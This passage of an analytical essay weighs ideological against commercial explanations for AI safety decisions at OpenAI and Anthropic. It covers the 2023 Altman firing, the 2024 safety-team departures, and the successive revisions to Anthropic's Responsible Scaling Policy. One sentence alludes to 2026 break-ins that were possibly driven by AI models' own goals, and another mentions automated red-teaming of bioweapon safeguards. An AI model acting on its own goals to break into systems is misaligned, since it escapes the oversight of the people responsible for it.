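Testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit also suggests that Sutskever initiated the decision. Toner testified that it began when he came to her with his concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than to any single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya,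 2026) reports that he had spent months gathering evidence.

Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman's statement was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked Murati whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, recalled that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without proper notice to its members (Mint, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*).

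Altman denied being dishonest, and the jury never ruled on whether he was. Several witnesses had reasons to think badly of him. Murati and Sutskever both run competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats. Sutskever's 2023 memo is better evidence, because he wrote it before the lawsuit and before he had a rival company.

Doubts about Altman's honesty therefore explain the firing better than effective altruism does, but the two are hard to separate completely. *Gods and Demons* describes how people who feared AI came to see Altman in the worst possible light because they thought he was turning their safety work into products. A director who expected AGI to be dangerous would also mind a false statement about a safety review more than a shoe company's director would mind a similar lie. The directors' beliefs about AI may have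 determined how much dishonesty they would tolerate, even if those beliefs did not lead them to invent examples of it.

If ideology drove OpenAI's safety agenda, the agenda should have faded once the believers left, and many left in 2024. Sutskever and Leike, who co-led the superintelligence project, resigned in May, ten months after the project began, and OpenAI broke up their team. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, estimated in the summer that the number of staff working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to 16.

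OpenAI's main loss was its separate team for controlling AI far more capable than people, a problem that did not yet exist. The company kept its tests for nearer dangers. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework a month after the firing and still uses a later one. It also published more papers on extreme risks in 2025 than in 2023, though it weakened its earlier promises to pause.

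This mixed record fits a weaker version of the ideological explanation, in which believers mattered most for work with no immediate use. The commercial explanation accounts for it about as well. A company that sells AI to businesses needs to know whether its models will help criminals, whoever sits on the board, and by 2025 legislators in California and Europe were making some of this testing compulsory. The order of events also makes it hard to blame the decline on the departures. Leike said he left because OpenAI was already giving safety too little priority. If so, the decline began before the departures and led to them.

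### Anthropic and the race

In a 2022 interview, Dario and Daniela Amodei described Anthropic as a small research group that had to build models close to the best available, because the problems that mattered would appear only in such models. They said they did not want to race ahead, build larger models than everyone else or add to the excitement about AI. By February 2026, investors valued the company at $380 billion, and its models were among the most capable in the world.

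*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, of the nonprofit Encode AI, gave Amodei evidence that Anthropic was racing. Calvin cited its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, the team it started to design its own chips, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He also objected to Anthropic's letter to Congress about the July 2026 break-ins. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test more than the models' goals in the letter, which it later partly took back.

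Amodei answered with his own list of decisions that had lost the company money or allies. They included delaying the release of its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting California's SB 53, falling out with the Pentagon and giving 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had compelled it to act.

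The two lists are compatible. The Amodeis always said that Anthropic needed to be near the front, but the company did not keep its early promise to go no further than that. The commercial explanation predicts this, but someone who sincerely believed a careful company should lead would have done much the same, so we can't tell from Anthropic's growth alone which explanation is right. Its safety policy is a better test because in it Anthropic wrote down beforehand what it would give up.

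### The promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The first version set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Its central promise, as quoted in PC Gamer, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

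In February 2026 Anthropic removed that language. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One measure that became a recommendation was security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model.

The promise always had an exception. GovAI found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global disaster. The second version broadened the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding, which Anthropic did not correct.

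Smaller changes tended to come just as a requirement was about to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level for the first time the same month. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of outside users, not from a few employees. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Reaching that threshold would have obliged it to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold in its new policy and kept only a much higher one.

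Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, the government had turned against regulation, and no single company could meet the highest requirements. RAND had called the strictest level of security "currently not possible" in a report. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision.

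The argument about competition can be made exact. Suppose that Anthropic is in the lead, and that the chance of catastrophe is *a* if it carries on and *s* if it pauses and keeps its lead. If a careless rival overtakes it, the chance is *b*. When a pause has a probability *r* of handing the lead to the rival, pausing makes the world safer only if

*r* < (*a* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*).

With invented values of 10% for *a*, 5% for *s* and 20% for *b*, a pause is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead is more than one in three. If the rival is much more dangerous and *b* is 50%, the limit drops to one in nine. The case against pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how reckless Anthropic thinks its rivals are, and a company has a strong incentive to believe they are very reckless.

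Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders no longer expect Anthropic to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they noticed that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because doing so could stop the company's work. They valued the regular risk reports that Anthropic promised instead, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

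Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, was in charge of the rewrite, which makes it a hard case for the view that ideology shapes safety policy. He argues that the old policy distorted safety work and that a company pausing alone would achieve little. His wife's shares in Anthropic could also lose value in a long pause. A longtermist could sincerely accept his argument or want to keep the promise, so knowing that a founder or adviser is a longtermist does not tell us what the company will do.

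It is also hard to explain the change as a judgment on the promise's merits. Anthropic dropped the promise as its models became more capable, when anyone responding only to the danger would have been more committed to it. The commercial explanation fits the timing best, since Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. Political change is a rival explanation, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would by then have imposed similar rules on everyone.

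Not every later revision weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a model that could largely automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over everyone else and cannot show that the risks are contained. Anthropic also met one of its new, non-binding goals almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. By 6 October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

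### Warnings, and a six-week delay

Anthropic's warnings did not weaken as its founders moved away from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei rejected the label in 2025, and that September her brother Dario put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. A year later he called for the whole industry to slow down. He did abandon some of the movements' vocabulary, telling an interviewer that he hated the term "p(doom)", the rationalists' shorthand for the probability of disaster. In his November 2026 essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of losing, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

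Between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, Anthropic warned more loudly but promised less about what it would do alone. A cynic would expect this, because a warning about the whole industry restricts a company less than a promise about its own models. A sincere founder who had given up on acting alone would also do this, and would ask for laws that bind everyone.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also asked for a law letting regulators block a model's training, as well as its release, if the risks were unacceptable. If Anthropic's closest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead.

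The delay is the best evidence in this episode against a purely commercial motive, especially as nothing in the rewritten policy seems to have required it. But Anthropic was also under other pressures that month. Just before the flotation, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, and the Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic also had more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, which a careful business would have wanted to fix anyway. The commercial cost of the delay will be clearer once Anthropic's rivals have released their next models.
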